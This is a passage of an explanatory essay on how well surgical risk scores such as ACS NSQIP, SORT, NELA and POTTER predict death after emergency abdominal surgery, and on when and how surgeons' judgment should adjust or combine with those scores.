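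The surgeons did less well with another group in the same trial. *Transcatheter versus Surgical Aortic-Valve Replacement in High-Risk Patients* (Smith, Leon and colleagues, 2011) reports on 699 people who could have open surgery but were at high risk, defined as at least a 15% risk of death within 30 days. Surgeons at each hospital decided who qualified, using an STS score of 10% or more as a guide. Among the patients who then had open surgery, the score predicted that 11.8% would die, and 8.0% did. The surgeons' minimum of 15% was further off than the score, at nearly twice the actual rate. Some of the gap may reflect the skill of the hospitals that took part. Even so, the surgeons' judgment seems to have been more reliable when they named a specific obstacle than when they judged a patient to be high-risk in general.

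Later trials and regulators continued to let surgeons overrule the score. *PARTNER 2A & SAPIEN 3* describes a trial of 2,032 patients at intermediate risk, defined as an STS score of 4% to 8%. A team of heart specialists could also admit patients with lower scores if they had conditions the score didn't cover. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved catheter valves on similar terms for patients whose earlier surgical valve had failed. Under the FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data*, a heart team judges whether the risk from open surgery is at least 8%, using the STS score and any illnesses the STS calculator doesn't measure.

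These teams had days or weeks to scan their patients and discuss each case. Even so, one patient in the 2011 study reached the operating table before anyone discovered that the aorta was too calcified for the planned operation.

### What an emergency does to the inputs

A surgeon has more reason to doubt a risk score in an emergency, because several of the facts used to calculate it may be guessed, out of date or missing.

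The ACS calculator needs a procedure code to estimate risk, but the surgeon may not yet know which operation the patient will have. *Assessing the risk* (Nag, 2015) notes that hospitals have recorded more than 400 different procedures as emergency laparotomies. The woman's surgeon might cut a single band of scar tissue or have to remove a long stretch of dead bowel.

The choice of code can matter a great deal. Hajibandeh's thesis summarizes 22 studies of emergency surgery in patients over 80. Within 30 days, 9% of patients had died after an operation to divide adhesions, 17% after removal of part of the small bowel and 21% after removal of part of the colon. Suppose a surgeon thinks that a patient of that age has a 70% chance of needing only the first operation and a 30% chance of needing the second. Using those averages, the sensible forecast is 0.7 × 9% + 0.3 × 17%, or 11.4%. No single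 code gives that answer, so the surgeon would have to run the calculator twice and use judgment to estimate the 70% and 30%.

The 2013 ACS model also lacked the reason for surgery, which probably explains why it underestimated the risk for patients whose colon was not getting enough blood. Bilimoria and colleagues expected the procedure code and the emergency field to make up for some of this, and they had already begun work on adding the reason. Their earlier calculator, for colon surgery alone, included it, and the average predicted death rates nearly matched the actual rates both for those patients and for patients with diverticulitis. A close match is expected because the team fitted the calculator to those same operations, but it shows that adding a single field can remove this particular error.

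In a plain logistic model, the emergency field multiplies the odds of death by the same amount for every patient, so lung disease carries the same weight in an emergency as in planned surgery. But a team can spend weeks treating a patient's lungs before planned surgery, and an emergency leaves no time for that. Suppose lung disease doubles the odds of death in planned surgery and quadruples them in emergencies, but the model multiplies them by 2.5 in both. If an emergency patient with lung disease would have an 8% risk with healthy lungs, the model predicts 18% when the true risk is 26%.

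Other weights could shrink, as mild diabetes may hardly matter in a patient already in septic shock. So a surgeon can be right that the weights change in an emergency and still not know whether to move the risk up or down. Newer methods have weakened this argument for overriding, since POTTER and the current ACS calculator can both learn from the data how risk factors combine. The argument is also weaker for the NELA score, because its weights come only from emergency laparotomies.

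Broad categories cause a similar problem. Among Hajibandeh's patients over 80, 39% of those in ASA class 4 died, as did 94% of the moribund patients in class 5. Bilimoria and colleagues combined the two classes when they described their patients. If their model did the same, it could not use ASA class to distinguish a very sick patient from a dying one, and surgeons see dying patients mostly in emergencies.

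Missing test results are harder to handle. The NELA score needs several blood tests, including creatinine, sodium and the white cell count. In the ACS registry, statisticians filled gaps with Buck's method, which estimates a missing value from the patient's other values. This works well if patients with missing results resemble those with complete records. In an emergency they may not, because the sickest patients can go to the operating theatre before the laboratory has finished. Filling the gap with a typical value then makes them look healthier than they are. Evans and colleagues add that there is often no time for tests such as an ultrasound scan of the heart.

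Even a complete set of results goes out of date. The 2013 ACS model takes one entry for sepsis, covering the 48 hours before surgery, with four levels from none to septic shock. A score that uses a single pulse reading can't distinguish a patient whose pulse has fallen from 140 to 110 after fluids, which is reassuring, from one whose pulse has risen from 85 to 110 in the past hour, which is alarming.

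Scores for single diseases suggest that timing matters. Nag describes the Boey score for perforated peptic ulcer, a hole in the stomach or the first part of the bowel. It gives one point each for severe illness, shock before surgery and a long-standing perforation. In a 1987 study, the death rate was 0% for patients with a score of 0, 10% for a score of 1, 45.5% for 2 and 100% for 3. Two later ulcer scores, Jabalpur and PULP, also count the hours since the perforation. The 2013 ACS calculator had no field for the time since perforation.

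### How one late result moves the risk

An invented example shows how much a single test result can change the estimated risk. Lactate is a waste product that builds up in the blood when tissue runs short of oxygen, so a high level can be a sign of dying bowel. Suppose the woman's lactate result arrives after the junior doctor has calculated the 4% risk. Of 1,000 patients whose entries match hers, 40 die and 960 survive. Suppose lactate is high in 24 of those who die and 96 of those who survive.

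| What the team knows | Patients | Deaths | Risk of death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator entries only | 1,000 | 40 | 4% |
| Lactate normal | 880 | 16 | 1.8% |
| Lactate high | 120 | 24 | 20% |
| Lactate high, surgeon finds living bowel | 80 | 8 | 10% |
| Lactate high, surgeon finds dead bowel | 40 | 16 | 40% |

A high lactate is six times as common in patients who die (60%) as in those who live (10%), so it multiplies the odds of death by six. A 4% risk, or odds of 1 to 24, becomes odds of 1 to 4, or a 20% risk. When the surgeon opens the abdomen, the risk changes again, to 40% or 10%, depending on what the surgeon finds.

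A normal lactate should lower the estimated risk, in this case to 1.8%. Surgeons who adjust only upwards will overestimate the risk for most of their patients.

The example also shows how an override can go wrong. The multiplier of six applies to patients who match on everything in the calculator. A surgeon is more likely to remember a multiplier from emergency patients in general, in whom high lactate goes along with sepsis and poor health. That multiplier might be ten, which would raise the 4% to 29%. This is too high, because the score already includes part of the lactate's effect.

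### Gaps that better data could close

Most emergency patients have had a CT scan and a lactate test by the time the surgeon decides, so a score could use both.

One candidate is sarcopenia, a serious loss of muscle that a radiologist can measure on a scan the patient has already had. Evans and colleagues measured it in 1,090 patients who had an emergency laparotomy in Birmingham between 2014 and 2020. On a slice through the lower back, they multiplied the area of muscle, adjusted for height, by how dense it looked, because muscle with fat in it is less dense than healthy muscle. After allowing for the NELA score, patients with low values had roughly twice the odds of dying within 30 days (an odds ratio of 2.12, with a plausible range from 1.18 to 3.83). For a patient with a 4% risk of death, doubling the odds raises the risk to about 8%.

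The true effect may be smaller, because the team picked the cut-offs that best separated survivors from those who died in these same patients. They also had to leave out frailty, because the hospital hadn't recorded it for everyone. The study therefore can't show whether measuring muscle adds anything to what a surgeon notices at the bedside.

Another candidate is the Hajibandeh index, which combines five blood results. It multiplies C-reactive protein (a marker of inflammation), neutrophils (a type of white blood cell) and lactate, then divides by albumin and lymphocytes (another type of white blood cell). With infection in the abdomen, the first three tend to rise and the other two tend to fall. If lactate goes from 1.2 to 4.8 overnight and the other four results stay the same, the index quadruples.

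Hajibandeh combined the index with ASA class and sarcopenia in a model called HAS. In *HAS (Hajibandeh Index, American Society of Anesthesiologists Status, and Sarcopenia) Model*, Linganathan, Hughes and colleagues (2023) compared it with the NELA score in 818 patients at a hospital in south Wales. The c-statistic for predicting death within 30 days was 0.97 for HAS and 0.86 for the NELA score.

A c-statistic of 0.97 is suspiciously high. The study covered one hospital, only 57 patients died, and the people who built the model were among those who tested it. Linganathan and colleagues call for other researchers to check it. For death within 90 days, the c-statistic was lower, at 0.90. They also report that HAS classified 95% of patients correctly and the NELA score 92%, counting a predicted risk above 50% as a prediction of death. But 93% of the patients survived, so predicting survival for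 everyone would have been correct more often than the NELA score.

Hajibandeh also tested age over 80, a frailty scale, contamination of the abdomen and the need to remove bowel, but left them out of the HAS model because none added enough once it included the blood index, ASA class and muscle. If that holds up elsewhere, blood tests and scans can already provide some of what surgeons add by eye, and surgeons would have fewer good reasons to override a score that used those results.

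Researchers have not agreed on how to measure these things. Linganathan and colleagues found sarcopenia in 10% of their patients, while Evans and colleagues put 38% of theirs in the low-muscle group, largely because the two teams measured different muscles and used different cut-offs. Measuring muscle also takes radiologists' time, although Evans and colleagues expect software to do more of the work. Until scores include such findings, only the surgeon who has read the scan can take them into account.

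### What stays hidden until the operation

Even with blood tests and scans, the surgeon can't be sure before the operation how far pus or bowel contents have spread, how much bowel is dead, how dense the adhesions are or how much the patient will bleed.

Some scores use information that is only available once the operation is under way. Nag describes the surgical Apgar score, which is based on blood loss, lowest heart rate and lowest average blood pressure during the operation. In one study, nobody with a score of 9 or 10 died, compared with 13.8% of patients who scored 4 or less. Most of the patients were having general or vascular surgery, and researchers had not tested the score specifically in emergency laparotomy. Surgeons also cannot use it to decide whether to operate, because it can only be calculated after the operation. Nag concludes that such scores suit audits, and that only a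 score based on findings before surgery can help choose a patient's treatment.

In an emergency, even a surgeon who keeps strictly to the NELA score has to rely on judgment. Evans and colleagues list the score's inputs, which include the expected contamination of the abdomen, the severity of the operation and blood loss. A surgeon who uses the score before operating has to guess at these, so two surgeons who expect to find different things will get different scores for the same patient, even if neither overrides the score.

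After the operation, the team can replace those guesses with what the surgeon found. If the woman turns out to have dead bowel and a 40% risk, the team can still use that figure to get her an intensive care bed, although it is too late to help her decide about surgery.

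## The case for combining the score with the surgeon's estimate

A surgeon can notice something that a risk score leaves out and still be bad at turning it into a percentage. Some researchers try to solve both problems by having the surgeon examine the patient and record an opinion, then using a fixed rule to determine how much that opinion changes the calculated risk. Dawes favoured much the same division of labour.

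The ACS calculator, SORT and NELA each have a rule for combining the score with a clinician's judgment. The ACS calculator lets a surgeon raise the risk by fixed steps. The SORT website uses a formula to combine the clinician's estimate with the score. NELA lets a clinician's concern put a patient in its high-risk group. Only the SORT formula allows judgment to lower the risk as well as raise it.

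### Raising the risk by fixed steps

The ACS calculator's surgeon adjustment score has three settings. Setting 1 leaves the calculated risk alone. Settings 2 and 3 raise it to the average predicted risk for everyone who had that operation, plus one or two standard deviations. A standard deviation measures how widely a set of numbers is spread around its average. Bilimoria and colleagues gave these levels for an operation to remove part of the colon:

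| Outcome within 30 days | Average risk | Setting 2 | Setting 3 | Odds at setting 2, compared with average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 1.2% | 9.6% | 17.9% | 8.7 times |
| Cardiac arrest or heart attack | 1.1% | 4.1% | 7.1% | 3.8 times |
| Pneumonia | 2.3% | 6.0% | 9.6% | 2.7 times |
| Infection of the surgical site | 12.4% | 17.6% | 22.8% | 1.5 times |
| Any complication | 22.1% | 34.3% | 46.5% | 1.8 times |

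The setting changes every outcome at once. A surgeon who is worried about an average patient's weak heart and chooses setting 2 raises the odds of a cardiac event nearly fourfold, but also the odds of death almost ninefold and the odds of an infected wound by half. These multipliers come from how much the patients who had the operation differed from one another, not from medical reasoning. Predicted risks of death for this operation ran from 0.1% to 95.7%, and a few extremely sick patients are enough to make the standard deviation large. If an operation's patients were all much alike, the same setting would change the odds only a little, even if the surgeon had seen something just as alarming.

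The step can also raise the estimated risk far more than the finding justifies. Evans and colleagues found that low muscle roughly doubled the odds of death after emergency laparotomy. Doubling the odds for the average colon patient would raise the risk from 1.2% to about 2.4%, but the smallest step available raises it to 9.6%.

Bilimoria and colleagues justified the steps by pointing out that every estimate has a confidence interval, a range of plausible values, and that the surgeon was only moving the risk within that range. But that interval doesn't measure how much risk varies between patients with the same entries. A model built on more than a million operations may estimate the average death rate for those patients quite precisely, even though some of them are fit and others are close to death.

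Another flaw affects the sickest patients. The adjustment doesn't change a calculated risk that is already above the level for the chosen setting. If a man with a perforated colon and septic shock has a calculated risk of 25%, and the surgeon thinks it is closer to 60%, neither setting for this operation changes the 25%. In the 2013 data, patients whose colon had too little blood supply had an average predicted risk of about 22.5%, also above the top step. Many of them would have had other colon operations with their own steps, but the model underestimated risk most in this group, and an adjustment with a ceiling is least able to help such patients. Below the ceiling, the steps erase differences between patients. At setting 2, calculated risks of 1% and 9% both become 9.6%.

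Bilimoria and colleagues tested the setting by asking 80 surgeons at the College's 2012 congress to rate 10 patient descriptions on a five-point scale. The descriptions included illnesses or complicating factors that the calculator has no field for. Depending on the patient, 80% to 100% of the surgeons gave the most popular rating or one next to it. This is a generous definition of agreement, because when the most popular rating is 3, ratings of 2, 3 and 4 all count, and surgeons answering at random would agree 60% of the time.

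The test also compared the surgeons only with one another. If all 80 had overestimated the risk by the same amount, they would have agreed perfectly. Bilimoria and colleagues acknowledged that they had no quantitative evidence that the adjusted risks were more accurate. Long, Hildreth and colleagues (2020) later compared the settings with emergency patients' outcomes in *Evaluation of the Performance of ACS NSQIP Surgical Risk Calculator*.

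Surgeons can probably still adjust the calculated risk, perhaps in a slightly different form. The American College of Surgeons' help page for the calculator describes a "Surgeon Adjustment of Risk" button on the results screen, to be used only for significant risk factors that the entries haven't captured. Parts of that page are older than the current version, since one answer gives the number of predicted complications as 18 and another as 12. The College's opening page for version 4.0.4 doesn't mention the button. The calculator for children also has the button, according to the College's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

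Both help pages say that the button increases the predicted risk by one or two standard deviations, which literally means adding them to the patient's own risk. If the colon figures applied to the woman with the blocked bowel, her risk would rise from 4% to about 12% or 21%. Under the 2013 description, it would rise to 9.6% or 17.9%. The surgeon can get close to 20% either way, but only because the standard deviation for that operation happens to be about the size needed.

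### Letting past cases set the weight

Researchers can measure how much weight a clinician's estimate deserves by collecting enough estimates and recording which patients die. Wong and colleagues did this in SNAP-2, a study of one week of adult inpatient surgery at each of 274 hospitals in 2017. An ethical waiver let them include patients without asking for consent, which made the sample unusually complete. Two respected earlier studies had enrolled only 27% and 68% of the patients they screened.

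Before each operation, the patient's team placed the risk of death within 30 days in one of six bands, from below 1% to above 50%. According to the study's abstract, clinicians used subjective assessment alone in 88.7% of cases, but that figure includes every case that involved clinical judgment, even those where the team also used a score. Teams used no formal tool in 78.9% of cases, as mentioned earlier.

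Of the 22,631 patients, 317 (1.4%) died in hospital within 30 days. Wong and colleagues compared judgment with the score in the 17,845 patients whose teams had relied on judgment or ASA class alone, of whom 188 died. The c-statistic was 0.89 for the teams' estimates and 0.90 for SORT, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They then fitted a logistic regression that used both the team's band and the SORT risk. Its c-statistic was 0.92, and the improvement over either one alone was unlikely to be due to chance.

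The formula is:

ln(R / (1 − R)) = −6.403 + 0.04028 × S + c

R is the combined risk of death, S is the SORT risk in percent, and c depends on the risk band the team chooses. Suppose SORT gives a risk of 9% and the team chooses the band from 10.1% to 50%, for which c is 4.156. The right-hand side is then −6.403 + 0.363 + 4.156 = −1.884, which gives odds of 0.152 and a combined risk of about 13%. The table shows the combined risk for each band at three SORT risks.

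| Team's estimate | c | SORT 4% | SORT 9% | SORT 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1% | 0 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.6% |
| 1–2.5% | 1.487 | 0.9% | 1.0% | 2.4% |
| 2.6–5% | 2.365 | 2.0% | 2.5% | 5.6% |
| 5.1–10% | 3.074 | 4.0% | 4.9% | 10.7% |
| 10.1–50% | 4.156 | 11.0% | 13.2% | 26.1% |
| Above 50% | 5.028 | 22.9% | 26.7% | 45.8% |

If the woman's 4% had come from SORT, her surgeon's 20% would bring the combined risk to 11%. Unlike an average, the formula also corrects for overprediction, because both SORT and the teams predicted too many deaths in these hospitals. When SORT gives 4% and the team agrees, choosing the band from 2.6% to 5%, the combined risk is therefore only 2%. The formula may correct a little too far for anyone who wants to know the risk of dying anywhere within 30 days, because the study counted only deaths in hospital.

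The team's opinion affects the predicted risk more than the SORT score does. Moving from the 2.6–5% band to the 10.1–50% band multiplies the odds of death by six, while raising the SORT risk from 4% to 30% multiplies them by less than three. Part of the reason is that the formula uses the SORT risk as a plain percentage, so a tenfold rise from 0.4% to 4% increases the odds by only 16%. Half of the patients had a SORT risk of 0.4% or less, and three-quarters had 1.6% or less. For most patients, then, the formula mainly corrects the team's band, and SORT makes small distinctions within it. Using the logarithm of the SORT odds instead might have given the score more influence among low-risk patients.

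The bands may account for some of the gain. Two patients in the same band are tied, and the c-statistic counts a tie as half a correct ranking. SORT breaks those ties, but a team allowed to give an exact percentage might have broken some of them without it. The bands are also very wide where emergencies tend to fall, so the formula treats a surgeon's estimate of 12% the same as one of 48%.

Wong and colleagues found that the formula improved on the teams' estimates mostly by correctly lowering them. They hope the lower estimates will keep some low-risk patients out of critical care and prevent hospitals from cancelling operations for lack of a bed. But because the teams generally overestimated risk, a hospital could get part of the same benefit without a score by scaling down their estimates.

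The researchers also looked at whether the combined formula would help with decisions, such as whom to label as high-risk. A hospital that sets the cut-off at a 10% risk of death is in effect willing to accept nine false alarms for each death it correctly predicts. At that cut-off, each false alarm therefore counts against the formula one-ninth as much as a correct label counts for it. By this measure, the combined formula did better than SORT alone at almost every cut-off. P-POSSUM and another older score, the Surgical Risk Scale, did worse than labelling nobody at cut-offs above about 10%.

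Clinicians could combine a score with their own judgment in their heads. In SNAP-2, the teams that used a score or another formal test as well as their judgment ranked patients no better than the other teams did, with a c-statistic of 0.88. This is only weak evidence for using a formula instead, because the patients for whom teams used such tools died more than twice as often as the others and may have been harder to rank.

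### How far to trust the SORT formula in an emergency

The teams in SNAP-2 could look at anything in the notes, so a score could have influenced estimates recorded as judgment alone. The teams also treated the patients they had assessed. If they arranged a critical care bed because they were worried about a patient, the extra care could make a sound estimate look too high. Wong and colleagues suggest that future studies use estimates from clinicians who aren't involved in the patient's care. The estimates in SNAP-2 came from whole surgical and anaesthetic teams, so they don't isolate the surgeon's judgment.

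The weights are imprecise because the data included only 188 deaths. For the band above 50%, the true effect on the odds could plausibly be little more than half the published figure, or nearly twice as large. The researchers tested the formula on 1,000 random samples drawn from the same patients they had used to build it. This corrects for most of the overestimate in accuracy that comes from testing a model on its own data, but it can't show how well the formula would work in other hospitals or later years.

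The researchers didn't report separate results for emergencies, which is the study's most serious gap for emergency surgery. They repeated parts of the analysis in six ways, including by country, by surgical specialty and in patients having riskier operations, but not by urgency. Urgent and immediate operations made up 32% of the whole study and 77% of the deaths. As with the ACS calculator, the wide mix of patients may therefore have inflated the c-statistics. Among the 12,985 patients in the high-risk analysis, the c-statistic fell to 0.85 for judgment and 0.88 for SORT.

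No later study seems to have filled the gap. *Surgical Outcome Risk Tool (SORT) to predict 30-day postoperative mortality* tested SORT on 17,965 Swedish patients and found a c-statistic of 0.91, but did not include a clinician's estimate. *Validation of the Surgical Outcome Risk Tool (SORT) and SORT v2* included one, but studied surgery for pancreatic cancer, which is rarely an emergency. *The correlation between actual and predicted 30-day mortality*, a Romanian project by Iordache, Timofeiov-Tudose and colleagues, compares SORT with the NELA and ACS scores after emergency laparotomy. Because it relies on past records, it can use a surgeon's estimate only if someone wrote one down before the operation.

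Combining the score with the surgeon's estimate doesn't always help. In a smaller American study, adding surgeons' intuition to the ACS calculator left its c-statistic unchanged at 0.83, according to the American College of Surgeons' *Understanding the Value of a Physician’s Intuition when Assessing Risk Factors* (2023).

Clinicians can already use the combined formula on the SORT website. NCEPOD recommends that senior decision-makers provide the estimate. They should probably give it before seeing the SORT risk. If a surgeon sees 9% on the screen before choosing a band, the score influences the estimate, and the formula then counts the score twice. A surgeon who learns that the formula shrinks most estimates might also start giving higher ones to compensate. The formula's weights would then be wrong, because they are based on estimates from teams that weren't using it.

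### NELA's high-risk label

NELA uses clinicians' judgment to help classify patients as high-risk, without changing the calculated percentage. In addition to patients with a NELA score of 5% or more and those a clinician is concerned about, the *2026 Patient Report of the National Emergency Laparotomy Audit* (2026) counts patients as high-risk if they are frail or if nobody formally assessed their risk. Frailty means a score of 5 or more on the nine-point Clinical Frailty Scale, where 5 means needing help with tasks such as heavy housework.

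NELA therefore counts missing information as a sign of higher risk, while in the ACS calculator it counts by default as a sign of lower risk. Under NELA's rule, a team can't avoid the standards of care for high-risk patients by leaving out the assessment.

For the audit year that ended in November 2019, NELA (2020) also took each patient's predicted risk of death to be the higher of the model's figure and the clinicians' judgment, so clinicians could raise the model's figure but not lower it. Under that rule the woman's risk would be 20%, almost twice what the SORT formula would give for the same pair of estimates.

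Of the 23,561 patients in the audit, 9,759 had a NELA score of 5% or more, according to the Royal College of Anaesthetists. The wider definition, which also counts frailty, clinical concern and missing assessments, raised the number of high-risk patients by 2,243, or 23%, to 12,002. About 82% of the patients with high scores went straight to critical care after surgery. Subtracting these patients from the high-risk total gives a rate of 60% for the added patients, compared with 28% for those who weren't high-risk on any ground.

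Teams therefore seem to have taken many of the added patients seriously, although some may have qualified only because of a missing form. The 1,346 who went to critical care occupied beds that other patients might have needed. Whether those beds were well used depends on how many of the 1,346 would have died on an ordinary ward, and a count of admissions doesn't measure that.

The high-risk label also covers too wide a range of risks. *Beyond high-risk* points out that it puts patients with a 5% risk in the same group as patients with a 50% risk. Once the surgeon's concern has put the woman in the high-risk group, her label is the same whether the surgeon thinks her risk is 6% or 60%.

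### What it costs to let judgment only raise the risk

There are sensible reasons for a one-way rule. Bilimoria and colleagues were thinking of illnesses that the calculator might miss, and an extra illness usually makes surgery more dangerous. In decisions about critical care beds, an underestimate can also do more harm than an overestimate. A patient whose risk is underestimated may deteriorate on a ward, while an overestimate may waste a bed for a night or two. And a surgeon who could lower the number might unintentionally make an operation sound safer than it is.

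But a one-way rule makes a well-calibrated score predict too many deaths. In the earlier lactate example, a team that adjusts in both directions gives a risk of 20% to the 120 patients with a high result and 1.8% to the other 880, so it correctly expects 40 deaths. A team that can only raise the risk leaves the 880 at 4%, so it expects 59. Its estimate for the 120 is right, but its estimate for the 880 is too high because it ignores their lower results.

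Taking the higher of two estimates causes a similar error even when neither is biased. Suppose a patient's true risk is 5%, and the score and the surgeon each independently put it at 3% or 7% with equal probability. Each is right on average, but the higher of the two is 7% three times out of four, so it averages 6%. This error grows as the estimates become less reliable, and they are probably least reliable in emergencies. In SNAP-2, the clinicians and the scores both overestimated risk already, so taking the higher figure would have made the overestimate larger.

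The upward-only rule is harder to defend in the ACS calculator than in NELA's audit because the two serve different purposes. NELA's label is mainly meant to ensure that sick patients get senior doctors and critical care, so some overestimation may be acceptable. Bilimoria and colleagues built the ACS calculator to help surgeons and patients discuss risks and decide whether to operate. An inflated risk could lead a patient to refuse an operation that would have saved her life, especially as the calculator doesn't give the risk of waiting for comparison.

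SNAP-2 is weaker evidence for letting surgeons lower a score than it first appears. The formula succeeded mostly by lowering the teams' estimates, which doesn't show that teams were right whenever they thought SORT was too high. Yet the published weights still let teams lower the score a lot. If SORT gives 30% and the team chooses the band below 1%, the combined risk is 0.6%. Very few patients in the study can have had that combination, so the figure is extrapolated from other patients.

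A disagreement that wide might mean the surgeon knows the operation is trivial, or that a tired doctor has overlooked septic shock. The formula can't distinguish the two, and in the second case it would almost entirely cancel out SORT's high estimate. Before anyone acts on the 0.6%, a second clinician should examine the patient and check what the first one entered.

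## Who predicts better, surgeons or scores

Risk scores usually rank patients slightly better than surgeons do. Yang, Mullan and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive accuracy of surgeon gestalt for adverse postoperative outcomes*, reviewed 34 studies with 33,657 patients. Nine of the studies compared surgeons' predictions of death during or soon after the operation with risk scores, and in all nine, at least one score ranked patients better than the surgeons did. Where scores did better, their c-statistic was 0.05 higher on average. This means that if we paired each patient who had the outcome with one who didn't, the scores would correctly rate the first patient as higher risk in about five more of every 100 pairs.

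The scores predicted better than surgeons in all nine studies, but some of those results are weak evidence. One study of leg amputations tested every score the researchers could find for predicting death afterward, and when many scores are tested, the best one can beat surgeons by luck. A Spanish study of heart surgery tested a score on the same patients the researchers had used to build it. When they retested it on new patients, its advantage was no longer statistically significant. The largest gain, 0.13, comes from 30 written cases of chest surgery, in which only about two of the patients died. Six of the nine studies were about heart or chest surgery, so the average is less informative about emergency abdominal operations.

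Surgeons also usually overestimated deaths. In five of the six studies with enough data to check, they predicted between 1.5 and 2.2 times as many deaths as occurred. In the three of these that covered planned and urgent heart surgery, the score also overestimated deaths, but it predicted only 1.2 to 1.3 times as many as occurred.

Yang and colleagues suggest that surgeons asked about operative deaths may be thinking further ahead than 30 days. *Predicting mortality in high-risk coronary artery bypass* (Cornwell and colleagues, 2012) provides some support. Surgeons estimated an average risk of death of 12.0% for 181 heart bypass patients. Only 6.1% died within 30 days or before leaving hospital, but 11.0% had died by 180 days. However, the study included only patients whose risk the surgeon had estimated at 10% or more. This could bring in patients whose risk had been overestimated and leave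 out those whose risk had been underestimated, so the surgeons were bound to look pessimistic.

A longer view can't fully explain the overestimates. In the amputation study, surgeons gave separate estimates for 30 days and a year, and the senior surgeons still predicted 1.8 times as many 30-day deaths as occurred. Yang and colleagues also suspect that surgeons are deliberately cautious, and that they more easily remember patients who died than those who recovered without trouble.

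Surgeons were worse at ranking patients by their risk of complications, with c-statistics from 0.64 to 0.78. Scores predicted complications around the time of surgery better than surgeons did in five of the seven studies that compared them, and worse in the other two.

### Judging patients in person and on paper

Two studies of emergency general surgery, each with 150 patients, compared surgeons with POTTER, the decision-tree calculator for emergencies, but the surgeons worked from different information. In *Artificial intelligence versus surgeon gestalt in predicting risk of emergency general surgery* (El Moheb, Gebran and colleagues, 2023), 15 surgeons predicted outcomes solely from written descriptions of each patient's condition on arrival. In *Accuracy of Risk Estimation for Surgeons Versus Risk Calculators* (Huckaby, Dadashzadeh and colleagues, 2022), 17 surgeons at a Pittsburgh hospital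 estimated the risks for patients they were about to operate on. The great majority of surgeons at that hospital didn't routinely use a risk calculator.

| | El Moheb and colleagues | Huckaby and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What the surgeons judged | Written cases | Their own patients |
| Patients who died within 30 days | 17% | 15% |
| C-statistic for death, surgeons | 0.841 | 0.843 |
| C-statistic for death, POTTER | 0.880 | 0.848 |
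| Deaths surgeons predicted for each actual death | 2.19 | 1.12 |
| C-statistic for needing a ventilator, surgeons | 0.833 | 0.874 |
| C-statistic for needing a ventilator, POTTER | 0.928 | 0.876 |

POTTER ranked the written cases better than the surgeons did, but the two were level in Pittsburgh. The difference comes almost entirely from POTTER, which did worse in Pittsburgh. A written case leaves out what a surgeon notices at the bedside, such as how grey or breathless the patient looks, but this doesn't seem to explain the difference, because surgeons ranked patients' risk of death about as well in person as on paper (0.843 and 0.841).

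The explanation could still be right if the Pittsburgh patients were harder to rank by risk, but seeing them in person helped the surgeons enough to make up for the difficulty. Many had come from other hospitals, sometimes after a delayed diagnosis, and some had received transplants. Huckaby and colleagues think surgeons may allow for these factors better than a calculator can. The ventilator results fit this explanation, since the surgeons did better in person than on paper while POTTER did worse.

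Several other explanations are just as plausible. One is chance, because only 23 of the Pittsburgh patients died. The surgeons' true c-statistic there could reasonably be anywhere from 0.77 to 0.92, which includes all four of the c-statistics for death in the table. Some Pittsburgh patients also lacked blood results that the calculators needed, which may have made POTTER less accurate. Several of POTTER's makers took part in the written-case study, and they may have been better than most at using it to make predictions. Surgeons predicting ventilator use in person had a further advantage, because their own team helps decide how long a patient stays on a ventilator.

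Written cases seem to distort surgeons' percentage estimates more than their ranking of patients by risk. Surgeons judging written cases predicted more than twice as many deaths as occurred, but in Pittsburgh they predicted about 26 deaths and 23 patients died. POTTER and the ACS calculator each predicted about 19. In the review by Yang and colleagues, the largest overestimate of deaths and the only underestimate both come from written cases.

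Huckaby and colleagues report that the surgeons and both calculators underestimated deaths. This is because they mainly compare the death rate with the median prediction, which was 8.5% for the surgeons. But the average prediction should match the death rate if a forecast is well calibrated, and the surgeons' average was 17%. Most patients had a low predicted risk and a few had a very high one, which raised the average well above the median.

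Surgeons and POTTER had tied c-statistics for prolonged ventilation, according to the study's full results. The abstract reports 0.801 for surgeons and 0.722 for POTTER, but the full results give those figures for kidney failure. The surgeons' percentages for ventilation were more accurate. They predicted that 30% of patients would need it, which was exactly right, while POTTER predicted 17%. The surgeons also had a better Brier score, 0.126 against 0.175.

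For kidney failure it was the other way round. The surgeons ranked patients better but predicted almost twice as many cases as occurred, and their Brier score was worse than POTTER's. Their predictions of abdominal infections were little better than guessing, with a c-statistic of 0.514. A surgeon who predicts one outcome well may therefore predict another poorly, as Kahneman and Klein warned of professionals in general.

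Other studies of real patients make it unlikely that written cases account for most of the scores' advantage. *Systematic review and narrative synthesis of surgeons' perception of postoperative outcomes* (Dilaver, Gwilym and colleagues, 2019) excluded written cases, and scores still ranked patients better than surgeons did in six of the seven studies that compared c-statistics for death. In the later review, the five studies of real patients that tested only one or two scores averaged a gain of about 0.04, the same as in the written cases used by El Moheb and colleagues.

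Two of those five were about emergencies. One covered only tears in the aorta. The other, *Prospective comparison of POSSUM and P-POSSUM with clinical assessment of mortality* (Hobson, Sutton and colleagues, 2007), covered several kinds of surgery and collected clinicians' estimates for 163 patients before their operations. The c-statistic was 0.903 for surgeons, 0.907 for anaesthetists and 0.946 for POSSUM, the older score behind P-POSSUM. But the comparison unfairly favoured POSSUM, because it uses facts about the operation itself, such as blood loss, which the clinicians could only guess beforehand.

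### When surgeons could see POTTER's prediction

El Moheb and colleagues randomly divided 30 surgeons into two groups. The 15 already described made their predictions without help, while the other 15 saw POTTER's predictions before giving their own.

| C-statistic | POTTER alone | Surgeons alone | Surgeons shown POTTER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 0.880 | 0.841 | 0.870 |
| Needing a ventilator | 0.928 | 0.833 | 0.834 |
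| Bleeding | 0.832 | 0.735 | 0.811 |
| Pneumonia | 0.837 | 0.753 | 0.803 |
| Septic shock | 0.816 | 0.820 | 0.712 |

The surgeons who saw POTTER's predictions were better than the unaided group at ranking patients by their risk of death, bleeding and pneumonia. They were no better at ranking patients by their risk of ventilator use, even though POTTER did this much better than either group, so they seem to have given its prediction little weight.

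The septic shock result is strange. POTTER and the unaided surgeons predicted it about equally well, so surgeons who saw POTTER's predictions should have lost little by leaning towards either those or their own judgment, but they did much worse. The two groups had different surgeons, and with only 15 in each, a few poor forecasters could have affected the result. The difference may also be due to chance. Either way, showing surgeons a good prediction doesn't guarantee that they will make a better one.

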